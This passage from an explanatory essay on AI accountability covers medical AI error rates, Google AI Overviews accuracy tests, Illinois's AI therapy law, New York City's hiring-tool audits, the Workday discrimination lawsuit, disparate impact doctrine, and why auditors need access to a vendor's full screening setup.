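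Anyone who doubted in 2023 that AI could handle difficult medical reasoning should take that result seriously. But it doesn't show whether a system writes accurate notes or prescriptions, which was Luccioni's example, and a high average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. The system was also wrong on about one in six hard cases. A physician who makes a serious mistake can lose a license or face a malpractice suit. When a hospital's AI system makes one, responsibility could lie with the developer, the hospital or the doctor who accepted the advice, and a higher score doesn't help settle which.

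The guide also predicted conversational search, and Conitzer worried about what would happen to businesses when people asked a chatbot which neighborhood to stay in. In a New York Times test described in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google's AI summaries answered 85% of factual questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct February answers. Google said the test had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for.

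### Who is liable and who may inspect

Lawmakers have filled some of the gaps that Luccioni described. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law deals with the virtual therapist in one state, but it doesn't help patients elsewhere or those harmed by a faulty prescription.

Hiring law has gone further toward what Conitzer wanted. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Discrimination* (Hulle, 2023) explains that New York City requires employers to tell applicants when they use automated hiring tools and to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The rule took effect in July 2023. But the audits cover only race and gender, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, so a tool could pass while screening out disabled applicants, the kind of harm the guide described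 in exam software. Federal guidance had warned in 2022 that such screening violates the Americans with Disabilities Act. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk and requires assessments and ongoing monitoring.

American courts are also beginning to consider whether the companies that sell these tools can be held liable. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling didn't decide whether the claims are true. Farahany, who teaches AI law and policy, says Workday's system has rejected 1.1 billion applications, which shows how much is at stake but isn't evidence of discrimination.

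Some lawyers thought such cases needed no new law. Selmi (2022) argued that algorithms would probably discriminate less than people do, and that courts could handle the exceptions under the doctrine of disparate impact. The doctrine suits software, which has no intent, because it lets people challenge a practice that harms one group more than others without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Gao and colleagues' results give some support to Selmi's claim that algorithms would discriminate less, since most of the newer models either showed smaller gaps between Black and white applicants than the field experiment did or favored Black applicants.

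The second half looks weaker than it did in 2022, because the federal government has retreated from the disparate impact doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules against discrimination in federally funded programs to carry out an executive order from that April. Banks (2026) expects AI to perpetuate racial disparities even where nobody intends it, and wants lawmakers and courts to strengthen the doctrine. Private lawsuits can continue under existing statutes, but rejected applicants must find lawyers and evidence themselves.

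Evidence is hard to get without access to the system. The researchers who tested hiring models could write the instructions, invent the applicants and change one detail at a time, but a rejected applicant can do none of this. Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should examine the complete screening system, including its instructions, rules and permissions, because the same model behaves differently in different setups. A vendor could choose a model that does well in published tests and then have it pick between two applicants with no ties allowed, the setup that produced the large disparity in Chen and Xiao's experiment. An auditor would have to see the vendor's instructions and settings to discover this.
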